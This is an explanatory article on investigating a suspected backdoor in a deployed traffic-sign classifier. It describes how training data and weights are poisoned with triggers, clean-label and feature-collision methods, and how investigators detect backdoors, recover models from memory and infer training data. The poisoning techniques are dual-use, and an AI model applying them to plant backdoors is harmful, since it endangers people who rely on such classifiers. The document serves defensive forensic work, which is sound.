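# Forensic investigation of a possibly poisoned image classifier when its exact model and training data are unknown

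## Poisoning, backdoors and what investigators may be able to see

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled training examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can change those examples can therefore change the behaviour. Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Its best-known result is a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image. The model works normally on images without the trigger.

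A suspected backdoor in a working classifier is often hard to investigate. The network may run on a supplier's server, the supplier may say little about where it came from, and the training images may no longer exist. The form of the tampering and the investigators' access to the model determine what they can find out.

### From pixels to a label

A neural network takes an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers, the weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits into confidence scores, which are positive and sum to 1:

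confidence in class *i* = exp(logit of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

With three classes and logits of 6, 3 and 1, the exponentials are about 403, 20 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives confidence scores of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The hard label is the name of the top class. An online classifier may return logits, confidence scores or only the hard label, and this affects which changes an investigator can detect. For example, if a sticker on a sign lowers the top score from 0.947 to 0.60, an investigator can see the drop in the confidence scores but not in the hard label, which stays the same.

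*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first demonstration of backdoors in image classifiers, describes training as a search for the weights that minimise the total loss over the training examples. The loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the dataset's label, so it is 0.05 when that confidence is 95% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training does not check whether the label is true. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" produces a large loss until the weights change to fit it, and a large network can fit a great many such examples. After training, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images not used in training.

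Developers usually fine-tune an existing network instead of training one from random weights. They take a network that someone else trained on a large public collection of images and continue training it on their own, smaller set. This saves a lot of computing, but it also carries over whatever the earlier trainer put into the weights.

### Poisoned data, with and without a trigger

In the simplest backdoor, the attacker copies some training images, stamps a trigger on each copy and labels the copies as the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. The share of poisoned examples in the training set is the poisoning rate. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The tampered networks' error rate on clean digits was at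 most 0.17 percentage points higher than an untampered network's, and they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. Because a validation set holds only clean images, testing on it does not reveal the backdoor.

The same method worked on street signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, a backdoored sign detector classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The team then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

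A trigger can be a sticker or some other change to the image. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) shows traffic signs altered by five kinds of trigger: a patch, a faint overlay of a second image, a colour filter, a slight geometric warp and an algorithm-generated pattern. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a long-running test programme by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, some triggers worked only on one class of sign, only in one part of the image or only in one colour. To build the class-specific ones, the testers also put the trigger on other signs and left those labels correct, so that the network would respond to the combination of sign and trigger, not to the trigger alone.

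Wrong labels make poisoning easier to detect, because a person who looks through the "speed limit" folder will notice the stop signs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. This alone tends to fail, because the model can learn to recognise a speed-limit sign by its digits without relying on the trigger. The attacker therefore first alters the images slightly to make their ordinary features less useful, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, trace the method to Turner, Tsipras and Madry, who altered the images using adversarial perturbations (small computed changes to pixels) or a generative model.

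Some poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker picks one photograph in advance and arranges for the trained model to misclassify it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, describe the standard technique, feature collision. The attacker takes an ordinary image of the desired wrong class and adjusts it so that it still looks the same to a human, which keeps its label correct, but the network's inner layers represent it like the chosen photograph. Training then shifts that whole region of the network's internal space, including the chosen photograph, towards the wrong class. An investigator who searches such a model for a trigger will not find one, since the model gets one image wrong and works normally on everything else.

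Zhao and colleagues also cover untargeted poisoning, which is meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy. It is of less concern here because an ordinary accuracy test exposes the damage.

### Tampering that leaves the data alone

Attackers with access to the model can tamper with it without altering its training data. Reese and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from changes to the model's weights and changes to its architecture, the layout of its layers and functions.

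*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tested an early attack that altered a model's weights without using any of the original training images. The attack's inventors designed a trigger to excite particular neurons (single units in the network) as strongly as possible, then retrained the network to connect those neurons to the attacker's target class. Two face-recognition models altered in this way assigned 99.9% and 97.6% of triggered images to that class. Searching the original dataset could not have revealed the cause. Abbasi and colleagues describe even harder cases, in which an attacker flips a single bit in the memory of the machine running the model, so that the running network differs from the stored file.

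A backdoor in the architecture might be a pooling layer or an activation function that contains a hidden rule. Reese and colleagues think this kind of backdoor is comparatively easy to find, because most classifiers follow well-known published designs and a buyer can ask the supplier to justify any departure from them. This is reasonable if the buyer has the network definition, but it doesn't help someone who can only send images to a server.

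A backdoor can reach a model through a base network that its developer downloaded in good faith and then fine-tuned. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one built on a clean base (72.7%). With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, whereas the network with the clean base scored 70.2% on the same images. Multiplying the input weights of the backdoor neurons by 20 before retraining lowered the triggered accuracy to 45.1%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 68.3%. The backdoor survived retraining, though it now caused errors in general instead of producing one chosen label.

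### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label:

attack success rate = triggered images that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered images tested

Suppose investigators stamp a suspected trigger on 500 sign images, 20 of which already belong to the target class, and the model assigns 470 to that class, including those 20. The rate is 470/500, or 94%. Many researchers exclude images that already belonged to the target class, which gives 450/480, or 93.75%. Popovic and colleagues include them and note that the choice makes little difference when the rate is near 100%. It makes more difference when the rate is low. If the 20 images are included, a trigger with no effect would still score 4%, because the model would assign those images to the target class anyway.

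Class-specific triggers distort the figure further. If the trigger works only on stop signs, and the 480 remaining images include 25 stop signs, a perfect backdoor scores 25/480, about 5%. Measured on stop signs alone it scores 100%. An investigator who averages over all classes could easily overlook it, so the rate needs computing for each pair of true class and target class as well as overall. (With 43 classes there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs, which is one reason why these backdoors are tedious to hunt.)

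### Three levels of access

Security researchers use three terms for how much an attacker knows about a model, and the same terms can describe investigators. Black-box access means that investigators can only send images to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the type of network or a public dataset used in training. White-box access gives them the architecture and all the weights, though not necessarily the training data. Usage varies, and Abbasi and colleagues apply "white-box" to a defender who has the model's internals, the training data or both.

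| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the suspect model | Yes, within the service's limits | Yes, within the service's limits | Yes, without limit on one's own machine |
| Train comparison models | Only from guesses about network and data | Yes, with the known network type and public data | Yes, with the exact architecture |
| Compute gradients | No, only rough estimates from many queries | On the comparison models only | Yes, on the suspect itself |
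| Read the weights | No | No | Yes |

Many detection methods rely on gradients. A gradient measures, for each pixel, how much a small change in that pixel would raise the score of a given class. An investigator who has the weights can compute all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network. Without the weights, the investigator can estimate them by changing one value at a time and watching the confidence scores. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so estimating a single gradient this way takes over 3,000 queries. If the service returns only hard labels, most of those queries will show no change.

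Comparison models, or reference models, are networks that investigators train themselves, some clean and some deliberately poisoned, to learn how each kind behaves. Their value depends on how closely they resemble the suspect model. Grey-box knowledge often rests only on the supplier's description, and if that description is wrong or omits a dataset, the comparison can mislead investigators without any visible sign of error. White-box access removes much of the uncertainty about the model but does not establish the history of its training data. Even with this access, investigators may miss a backdoor, because cryptographers have constructed some that inspecting the weights may not reveal.

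### A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes

In a hypothetical case, a company's delivery vehicles use a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. The supplier describes it only as a residual network fine-tuned on public data. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. These networks come in many sizes. The vehicles' logs contain a handful of stop signs classified as speed limits, and several of those signs had a small sticker on them. Someone at the company suspects a backdoor. The investigators start with minimal grey-box access, since they can only query the classifier and read the supplier's description. They may obtain the weights later.

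The number 43 matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a well-known public dataset of 51,840 images showing more than 1,700 physical signs. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, sets aside 12,630 of those images as a test set. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network for this task, using a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attack success rate was 97.40%. Accuracy on clean signs was 96.51%, against 96.83% for a clean network with the same design, a difference of about 40 mistakes in 12,630 images. Two entries with no backdoor in the benchmark's original contest, built from similar networks, differed by more than a percentage point, so nobody could infer tampering from an accuracy near 96.51%.

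Five explanations could account for the misread stop signs:

- Someone planted images in a public dataset and the supplier trained on them unawares. If so, copies of the poison may still be there to find.
- The supplier tampered with the model, or somebody upstream did, such as an employee or the provider of the base network. The trigger then need not occur in any public image.
- The sticker happens to be a natural trigger, a pattern that works like a trigger on a model nobody tampered with.
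- The model is untampered and somebody carried out an evasion attack, which means computing a change to the sign, after training had finished, that pushes this model into error.
- The classifier simply made mistakes, as all classifiers do.

Poisoned public data and a dishonest supplier can leave identical behaviour in the model, and only the data or the supplier's records would separate them. Wang and colleagues distinguish evasion from a backdoor by whether the change can be reused, since a backdoor trigger works on almost any image, whereas an evasion change works only on the image it was crafted for. Trying a suspicious change on other images is a useful first test, but researchers have also found universal perturbations, single changes that fool a clean model on many images. Reese and colleagues therefore treat evasion as a confounder, and note that a small patch which causes strong misclassification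 could come from either a backdoor or evasion.

Ordinary error can be just as deceptive, because it clusters. The best entry in the German contest, a committee of networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human. More than 15% of its roughly 68 errors came from a single physical sign, a right-of-way diamond, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. Reflections and graffiti caused a few others. Anyone who saw only those failures might well conclude that a pattern on the sign was causing them. Confusion of shapes alone is a somewhat unconvincing explanation for the stop signs in the logs, though, because most of the contest's classifiers mainly confused signs of the same family, such as one speed limit with another or one warning triangle with another.

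Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the IARPA programme, and that many were plain misclassifications. The organisers tried to reduce them by building test models with high accuracy and some resistance to evasion, so that real backdoors would stand out. Investigators examining a model already in use cannot choose how accurate or resistant to evasion it is.

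### How to read a detector's results

A detector is a procedure that gives a model or an image a suspicion score. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of tampered items it flags. When tampering is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is tampered with, and that a detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models it flags 90 tampered and 495 clean, so a flagged model is tampered with only about 15% of the time. Tampered models are much more common in test collections. About half of the 19,264 models that the IARPA programme generated contained backdoors, so a flag is far more likely to be correct there than among models in ordinary use.

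Both rates depend on the cut-off score above which the detector flags a model as tampered. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three tampered models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the tampered model scores higher in 8 of the 9 tampered-clean pairs, and the ROC-AUC is about 0.89.

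Reese and colleagues explain why the programme adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure. The earlier measure, cross-entropy, penalised confident mistakes so heavily that the competing teams spent their time adjusting stated probabilities instead of improving detection. ROC-AUC avoids this because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models. That also makes it of limited use to an investigator with a single suspect model, who has nothing to rank and needs a cut-off with a known false-positive rate.

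The anomaly index gets round this by comparing the classes of one model with each other. Wang and colleagues introduced it to backdoor detection on the assumption that an attacker targets one class or a few and leaves the majority alone. Each class receives a score, in their method the size of the smallest patch that pushes images from all other classes into it. A backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class, so that class should need an unusually small patch. The index is

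anomaly index = |score − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the classes' distances from the median score. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as standard deviations when the scores follow a normal distribution. The usual cut-off is 2. The following scores are made up, for illustration only, with nine classes in place of 43:

| Class | Score (patch size) | Distance from the median (66) | Anomaly index |
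|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 50 | 4.82 |
| B | 58 | 8 | 0.77 |
| C | 61 | 5 | 0.48 |
| D | 64 | 2 | 0.19 |
| E | 66 | 0 | 0.00 |
| F | 70 | 4 | 0.39 |
| G | 73 | 7 | 0.67 |
| H | 79 | 13 | 1.25 |
| I | 90 | 24 | 2.31 |

The median distance is 7, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 7, or about 10.4. Class A stands out at 4.82. Class I also exceeds 2, but its patch is unusually large, which means it is hard to push images into that class. Wang and colleagues consider only unusually small patches. Medians are preferable here because one extreme value barely changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, class A would inflate the standard deviation it is measured against and would come out at only 2.3.

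Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that a class is an outlier, but that figure applies to a single score. If the scores of 43 classes in a clean model were independent and normally distributed, each would have about a 2.3% chance of being low enough to be flagged, and the chance of at least one being flagged would be about 63%. Real scores do not fit a normal distribution exactly. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, every clean model stayed below 2, including the one for German traffic signs, yet in a tampered face-recognition network with 1,283 classes the method flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the targeted one. For the traffic-sign classifier, an index of 2.3 on a single class would be weak evidence until clean comparison models had shown how often such a value occurs by chance, while an index near 5 would be much harder to attribute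 to chance.

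## Securing the evidence and identifying the model and its training data

An anomaly index is hard to interpret without clean models for comparison, and investigators can build useful ones only if they know roughly what kind of network they are examining and what data its developer used. They need to preserve the evidence before trying to find this out, because the supplier may update the classifier at any time, and testing a new version would reveal little about why the old one misread the stop signs.

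### Preserving the system as it was

*Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023) lists the evidence specific to AI systems: the training data, any other data the model has processed, the system itself and its internals. Sometimes investigators can obtain only a similar system, such as another drone of the same type. The delivery company could likewise examine a second vehicle, as long as both run the same version of the classifier.

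If the classifier runs in the vehicles, investigators can take one off the road, cut its network connection so that no update arrives, and leave the computer running until they have copied its memory. If it runs on a server, they can only ask the supplier to keep the current version and then check that it does. They can check by sending the same few hundred ordinary sign images at the start and end of every session. If the confidence scores change by more than the last decimal places, the supplier has probably changed the model or the software around it. Identical scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update that removed only the response to a trigger would not affect the scores for ordinary images.

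The software between the camera and the network crops the sign out of the frame, resizes it and may compress it, and any of these steps can weaken a trigger. For example, halving the image's width and height shrinks a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 2. Investigators therefore record each step and keep both the full camera frames from the incidents and the crops that the network received. For every query, they save the exact file they sent, the time, the complete response and any version number the service returns.

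Investigators also compute a cryptographic hash of each file they obtain, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even a single bit of the file does. Anyone can recompute the hash later to confirm that the file is still the one the investigators received. A matching hash doesn't show that the supplier handed over the right file, so to check this, investigators run their control images through the supplied model and compare its scores with the deployed model's.

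### Recovering the model from memory

Even an honest supplier may have no file that matches the running model, since some classifiers continue to learn from new images after deployment. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, built a tool named AiP that recovers a network from a copy of the computer's memory. It needs a copy of the main memory and, if the network runs on a graphics processor (GPU), of the GPU's memory too. It then works in three phases:

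1. AiP searches the main memory for the object that represents the whole network in TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two most popular software frameworks for neural networks. This object lists the layers and the shapes of their weight arrays.
2. It looks for arrays that match the list. Memory also contains remnants of deleted arrays, so AiP discards any with broken pointers and any that the program no longer uses. The GPU holds only long runs of numbers, and the pointers in main memory show where each array begins.
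3. It copies the weights into an empty network of the same design on the investigators' own computer.

In tests on 30 models, 24 of them image classifiers, AiP recovered every layer and every weight. The largest model had 94.6 million weights. Each recovered model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and just under six hours.

Next, the team simulated an investigation of traffic-sign classifiers that continued learning after deployment. They fed poisoned images to 24 classifiers, with "speed limit" as the target class. A detector that used only queries missed all 24 backdoors and took 41 to 58 hours per model. *Neural Cleanse*, which needs the weights, flagged the speed-limit class in all 24 recovered models and took about an hour and a half per model. It also wrongly flagged another class in four of them. (The paper's text counts 32 correct detections,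 but its results table lists 24 poisoned models and eight clean entries.) *Neural Cleanse* flagged nothing in the clean entries, but eight are too few to show how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

The perfect detection score is a little odd, because some of the backdoors barely worked. One type of trigger had attack success rates of only 3.6% to 12.9%, and one model with a different trigger reached 1.3%. Since all 24 models shared a target class, the detector may have partly reacted to the extra training images labelled "speed limit". Varying the target class would help settle this.

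Oygenblik and colleagues also copied the memory of a network that was still learning, once every five minutes. Once poisoned images entered its training data, the attack success rate rose from almost zero to 97.9% within one interval, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 95%. After two more intervals of clean training, the attack success rate was still 97.4%. A copy made before the poisoning would have contained no sign of the attack, so investigators need one made as soon as possible after an incident. Earlier backups would help to date the change.

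AiP requires a complete memory copy and a standard framework. Secure enclaves, which are protected regions of memory, can block the copying. The delivery company may be able to copy the memory of its own vehicles, but it would need the supplier's cooperation or a court order to copy the memory of the supplier's server.

Having the weights may not be enough to run the network. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 14 customised models from their recovered weights and structure, but failed with 13 because the code for custom layers was missing. Their tool, Zen, also recovers that code from memory, and all 14 models then ran with almost exactly their original performance. Zen works on systems written in Python. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues reverse engineer networks compiled into a device's machine code by analysing the program while it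 runs.

### Inferring the architecture from the answers

Investigators who can't obtain the weights still need a suitable clean model for comparison. Schneider and Breitinger show why with a simulated drone that films football matches but has been trained to attack a player with a particular shirt number. They could observe individual neurons, and looked for groups that responded mainly to that number. When the drone's ordinary task was to follow the referee, such groups appeared in the malicious network but not in a clean one. When it included telling players apart by number, the clean network contained some too. The average score for such responses in its top layers was 0.4%, compared with 1.3% in the malicious network. Without the clean network, an investigator could easily have mistaken normal behaviour for tampering.

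A comparison model should resemble the suspect classifier, so investigators try to infer the suspect classifier's design. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) trains a second network, a metamodel, to predict the properties of other networks from their outputs. Oh and colleagues chose twelve properties, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the part of the dataset used. They trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with random combinations of these properties and discarded those with an accuracy below 98%.

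They sent the same 100 digit images to every remaining classifier. Each answer consisted of ten confidence scores, so each classifier produced a list of 1,000 numbers. The metamodel learned from 5,000 classifiers which properties go with which lists. To examine an unknown classifier, the team sent it the same 100 images and passed its 1,000 numbers to the metamodel. (With 43 sign classes, the list would have 4,300 numbers.)

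The metamodel's accuracy, averaged over the twelve properties, depended heavily on what the unknown classifier returned:

| Output for each of the 100 images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All confidence scores | 73.4% |
| All classes in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| Least likely class only | 54.4% |
| Most likely class only | 39.5% |
| Random guessing | 34.9% |

Good classifiers mostly agree on the top class, so a hard label, which gives only that class, is little help in identifying their design. With full confidence scores, the metamodel was most accurate on features such as max pooling (94.9%, against 50% for guessing), a layer type that keeps only the largest value in each small area. Oh and colleagues raised the average accuracy to 80.1% with specially computed query images. These images look unnatural and might alert a supplier who monitors queries, so ordinary images are safer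 at first.

For larger networks, the team predicted only the family, such as residual networks. They used 19 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and the metamodel picked the correct family out of five 90.4% of the time after 100 queries. Investigators could use a similar test to check the supplier's statement that the sign classifier is a residual network. The result would be misleading if the metamodel had not been trained on the true family, because it always picks one of the families it was trained on.

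In both experiments, the comparison networks and the unknown ones were trained on data from the same dataset. To test what happens when the datasets differ, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, trained a metamodel of the same type on classifiers of cartoons and applied it to classifiers of photographs and sketches. Its accuracy dropped from about 80% to about 40%, close to guessing. Their own method trains classifiers on several image styles and learns to ignore the differences between them. It needs only the suspect model's list of classes and confidence scores, and averaged 48% to 57% across seven test settings, where guessing gives 39.8%. This accuracy is too low to rely on for most individual properties. For the number of convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns), the method was right 38% to 44% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

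A wrong guess about the training data can lead to wrong conclusions about the architecture. If the supplier withholds even the meaning of the classes, *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to discover what sort of images the model expects. The investigator sends the model pictures from each ImageNet category, including rotated, shifted and noisy copies, and records what share of each category receives each hard label. In one example, an unnamed class was assigned to 94% of airliners, 92% of wings and 84% of warplanes, but also to 74% of hammerhead sharks. Sharks are far from aircraft in ImageNet's category tree, so the method drops them and concludes that the class contains aircraft.

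A copy of the model's behaviour made with images chosen in this way reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for one made with a general image collection. Zhang and colleagues do not try to find the exact training set, and very different sets could produce the same answers. The method adds little for the sign classifier, whose class names are known.

### Looking for a known base model

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, so it helps to know which public network the supplier started from. Most recent tests for this are for language models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspect model's outputs with those of a possible parent, since a fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to its parent's. *Stemma* (2026) requires raw scores from the known model but only ordinary text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model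 to evade the test, which may not hold when the supplier is under suspicion.

These methods don't carry over directly to the sign classifier, because a developer who turns a photo classifier into a sign classifier normally replaces its last layer. The base might have 1,000 outputs for everyday objects, while the suspect has 43 for signs. Investigators could fine-tune each candidate base on public sign images and check which one makes mistakes most like the suspect's, but they couldn't use the accuracy figures for language models to judge how reliable that comparison is. Identifying the base is much easier with the suspect's weights. Any early layers the developer froze during fine-tuning will match the public base exactly.

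*Achieving Zen* identifies the base in another way, by comparing the network structure and program code recovered from memory with a library of seven public models. It matched all 14 customised models to the right base, but the right base was always in the library. Because the comparison does not use weight values, a match shows whose design the developer used but not whether the developer also used that project's trained weights, which would contain any backdoor from a poisoned base.

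Some model owners add watermarks to their models so that they can be identified later. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which the owner adds deliberately and can activate under specific conditions, from fingerprints, which are features a model has anyway. In an image classifier, a watermark could look just like a backdoor, so investigators who find an unexplained trigger should ask the owner of the base model whether it is a watermark.

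### Testing whether the developer used a public dataset

Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in a model's training set. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, describe the usual starting point, which is that a model tends to have a lower loss on images it was trained on. A low loss alone proves little, because every good classifier is confident about a sharp, well-lit stop sign. The likelihood-ratio version of the test, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in 2022, allows for this by asking how confident similar models are with and without that image in their training data:

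likelihood ratio = probability of the observed score if the image was in training ÷ probability of that score if it was not

The score is usually ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the confidence in the correct label, because this tends to follow a normal distribution. Suppose investigators train 200 reference models, half with a certain stop-sign image and half without it. The scores average 6 with the image and 4 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The suspect's confidence is 0.9975, which gives a score of about 6. The ratio is then exp(0) ÷ exp(−2² ÷ 2), or about 7.4. If the investigators had previously put the chance that the developer used this image at 10%, they would now put it at about 45%.

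A cut-off score of 5 would correctly identify 84% of training images but mistake 16% of other images for training images. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would require a cut-off of about 7.1, which would identify only 14% of training images. At that false-positive rate, Carlini and colleagues identified fewer than a tenth of the training images in a standard set of small photographs. Scores of 6 and 7.1 correspond to confidences of 0.9975 and 0.9992, so a service that rounds to two decimal places would show both as 1.00.

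Investigators who have the model's weights can also test whether particular images were in its training set. Arazzi and Nocera fine-tune a small add-on to the network, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones, and compare how much the add-on changes. Images that the network has already learned should need only a small change with the correct labels. The score is the shuffled-label change divided by the sum of both changes, so a shuffled-label change of 3 and a correct-label change of 1 would give 0.75. Under this method, an image from outside the training set should score 0.5. However, an accurate classifier might also need little change to fit correct labels on signs it has never seen, so investigators should check the 0.5 baseline with images they know the developer did not use.

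A single image gives only weak evidence of whether a model was trained on it, so dataset inference combines evidence from many images. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed it in 2021 to show that somebody had copied a model trained on a private dataset, but the same idea can test whether a model was trained on a public one. Suppose that training on an image raises its score by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to be useful for one image. If investigators compare 400 images from the public training set with 400 similar unpublished images, the sampling error of the difference in average scores is √(1/400 + 1/400), or 0.071 standard deviations. The expected difference is 2.8 times as large, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 0.2% of the time.

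This calculation assumes independent images. The German traffic-sign benchmark has about 30 frames of each physical sign, so 400 images might show just 13 signs. If results for frames of the same sign rise and fall together and both groups have this structure, the sampling error grows to 0.39, and the difference can no longer be distinguished from it. Investigators should use one frame per sign. They also need comparison images that are equally difficult to classify, or the test will measure image quality instead of whether the model was trained on the images. Even these precautions may not be enough, because Szyller, Zhang and colleagues showed that the original method could wrongly flag models trained on entirely different images from the same source.

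The answers can also reveal which part of a dataset a developer used. In the digit experiments by Oh and colleagues, the metamodel identified the right option out of seven (the whole training set, either half or any of four quarters) 90.0% of the time. But it had been trained on hundreds of networks for each option, and a real developer may have mixed in private images. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) uses only hard labels to test whether a classifier was trained on synthetic images from a particular image generator.

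Even a convincing positive result would not show which version of a dataset the supplier downloaded. If an attacker had altered 400 of the benchmark's roughly 39,000 training images in one online copy, that copy and the original would share about 99% of their images, and a test on the shared images would give the same result for both. Only the altered images could distinguish the two copies, so investigators have to compare the available copies to find them. A negative result is not conclusive either, because these tests may miss the training data of a model that memorised little of it.

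### Gaining access through contracts and the law

A contract can secure information that queries would never reveal. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of image generators in which the provider keeps the weights secret but agrees to hand over the model's intermediate results for each input. The provider may also supply a small set of clean inputs for comparison. A company buying a sign classifier could ask for logits or neuron activations on the same terms. The auditor would have to trust the provider to supply genuine records, which is a weakness if the provider is a suspect.

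The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives public authorities stronger powers over high-risk systems. Providers must keep technical documentation of the system's design and the origin of its training data. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to that documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets. They can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess compliance and when tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights. Annex VII gives access to the trained model and its parameters, but only to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some systems before sale. Private investigators have none of these powers and would have to persuade an authority to act.

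The sign classifier would probably fall outside these rules because the Act leaves most requirements for safety components of vehicles to separate vehicle-approval law. The original text set the high-risk rules to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2027 for other regulated products, so they do not yet apply to those products in late 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products, so anyone relying on Article 74 would need to check the amended text first. The Commission's powers to investigate general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, but a network that only recognises road signs is not such a model.

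People harmed by a product may also be able to obtain evidence under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. It lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover a classifier already in the company's vehicles.

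## Searching for a trigger through queries alone

Without the weights or any records from the supplier, the delivery company can still look for a backdoor by pasting candidate triggers onto ordinary sign images, sending them to the classifier and checking whether the answers shift towards one class. It can't try every candidate. A patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels has 48 values, and even if each value could only be fully on or fully off, there would be 2⁴⁸ patterns, about 281 trillion, for every position on the image. A practical search therefore has to use the results of failed candidates to choose the next ones. Investigators who have the weights can use gradients for this, but those who can only send queries have to rely on small changes in the confidence scores or, if the service returns no scores, on the labels alone.

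### Estimating gradients from scores

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, adapted the idea behind *Neural Cleanse* to models whose weights are hidden. Their method, B3D, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that pushes ordinary images into it. A patch consists of a mask, which is 1 for the pixels to overwrite and 0 for the rest, and a pattern, which holds the new colours:

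triggered image = (1 − mask) × original image + mask × pattern

B3D tries to lower a loss that combines the usual training loss for the class under test with a penalty for every pixel in the mask. It estimates the gradient of this loss through random trials. For each pixel, B3D stores a probability that the mask includes it. In each step it draws 50 masks according to these probabilities, stamps each one on a batch of images and records the loss. The estimated gradient for a pixel is the average, over the 50 masks, of

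loss × 2 × (mask value − stored probability)

Suppose a pixel has a 0.5 probability of being included in a mask, and B3D draws only four masks. The two that include the pixel give losses of 1.0 and 1.2, and the two that leave it out give 2.0 and 2.2. The average is (1.0 + 1.2 − 2.0 − 2.2) ÷ 4, or −0.5. The negative value means the loss falls as the pixel's probability rises, so B3D raises the probability. Another 50 trials with slightly altered colours update the pattern in a similar way.

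Once it has a patch for every class, B3D computes the anomaly index of the mask sizes. It also flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median, because the index alone performed poorly on models with few classes.

Dong and colleagues trained 172 residual networks on German traffic signs, 43 of them clean and 129 with trigger patches of one to nine pixels. B3D classified all 172 correctly. A variant that used 4,300 computer-generated images did equally well, so investigators may not need real photographs. Identifying the target class was harder. In 58 of the 129 backdoored networks, B3D flagged at least one other class as well. The team examined one such case, in a classifier of photographs, and found that the second trigger worked, so poisoning aimed at one class can apparently make another class easier to reach too.

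### Working from labels alone

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) addresses services that return only a label, without confidence scores. Small changes rarely alter the label of a clear stop sign, so AEVA first blends the image with a picture from the class under test, adjusting the proportions until the label is about to flip. It then sends 200 randomly altered copies of the blend. It weights each alteration +1 if the service returns the class under test and −1 otherwise, and the average of the weighted alterations approximates the direction of the gradient.

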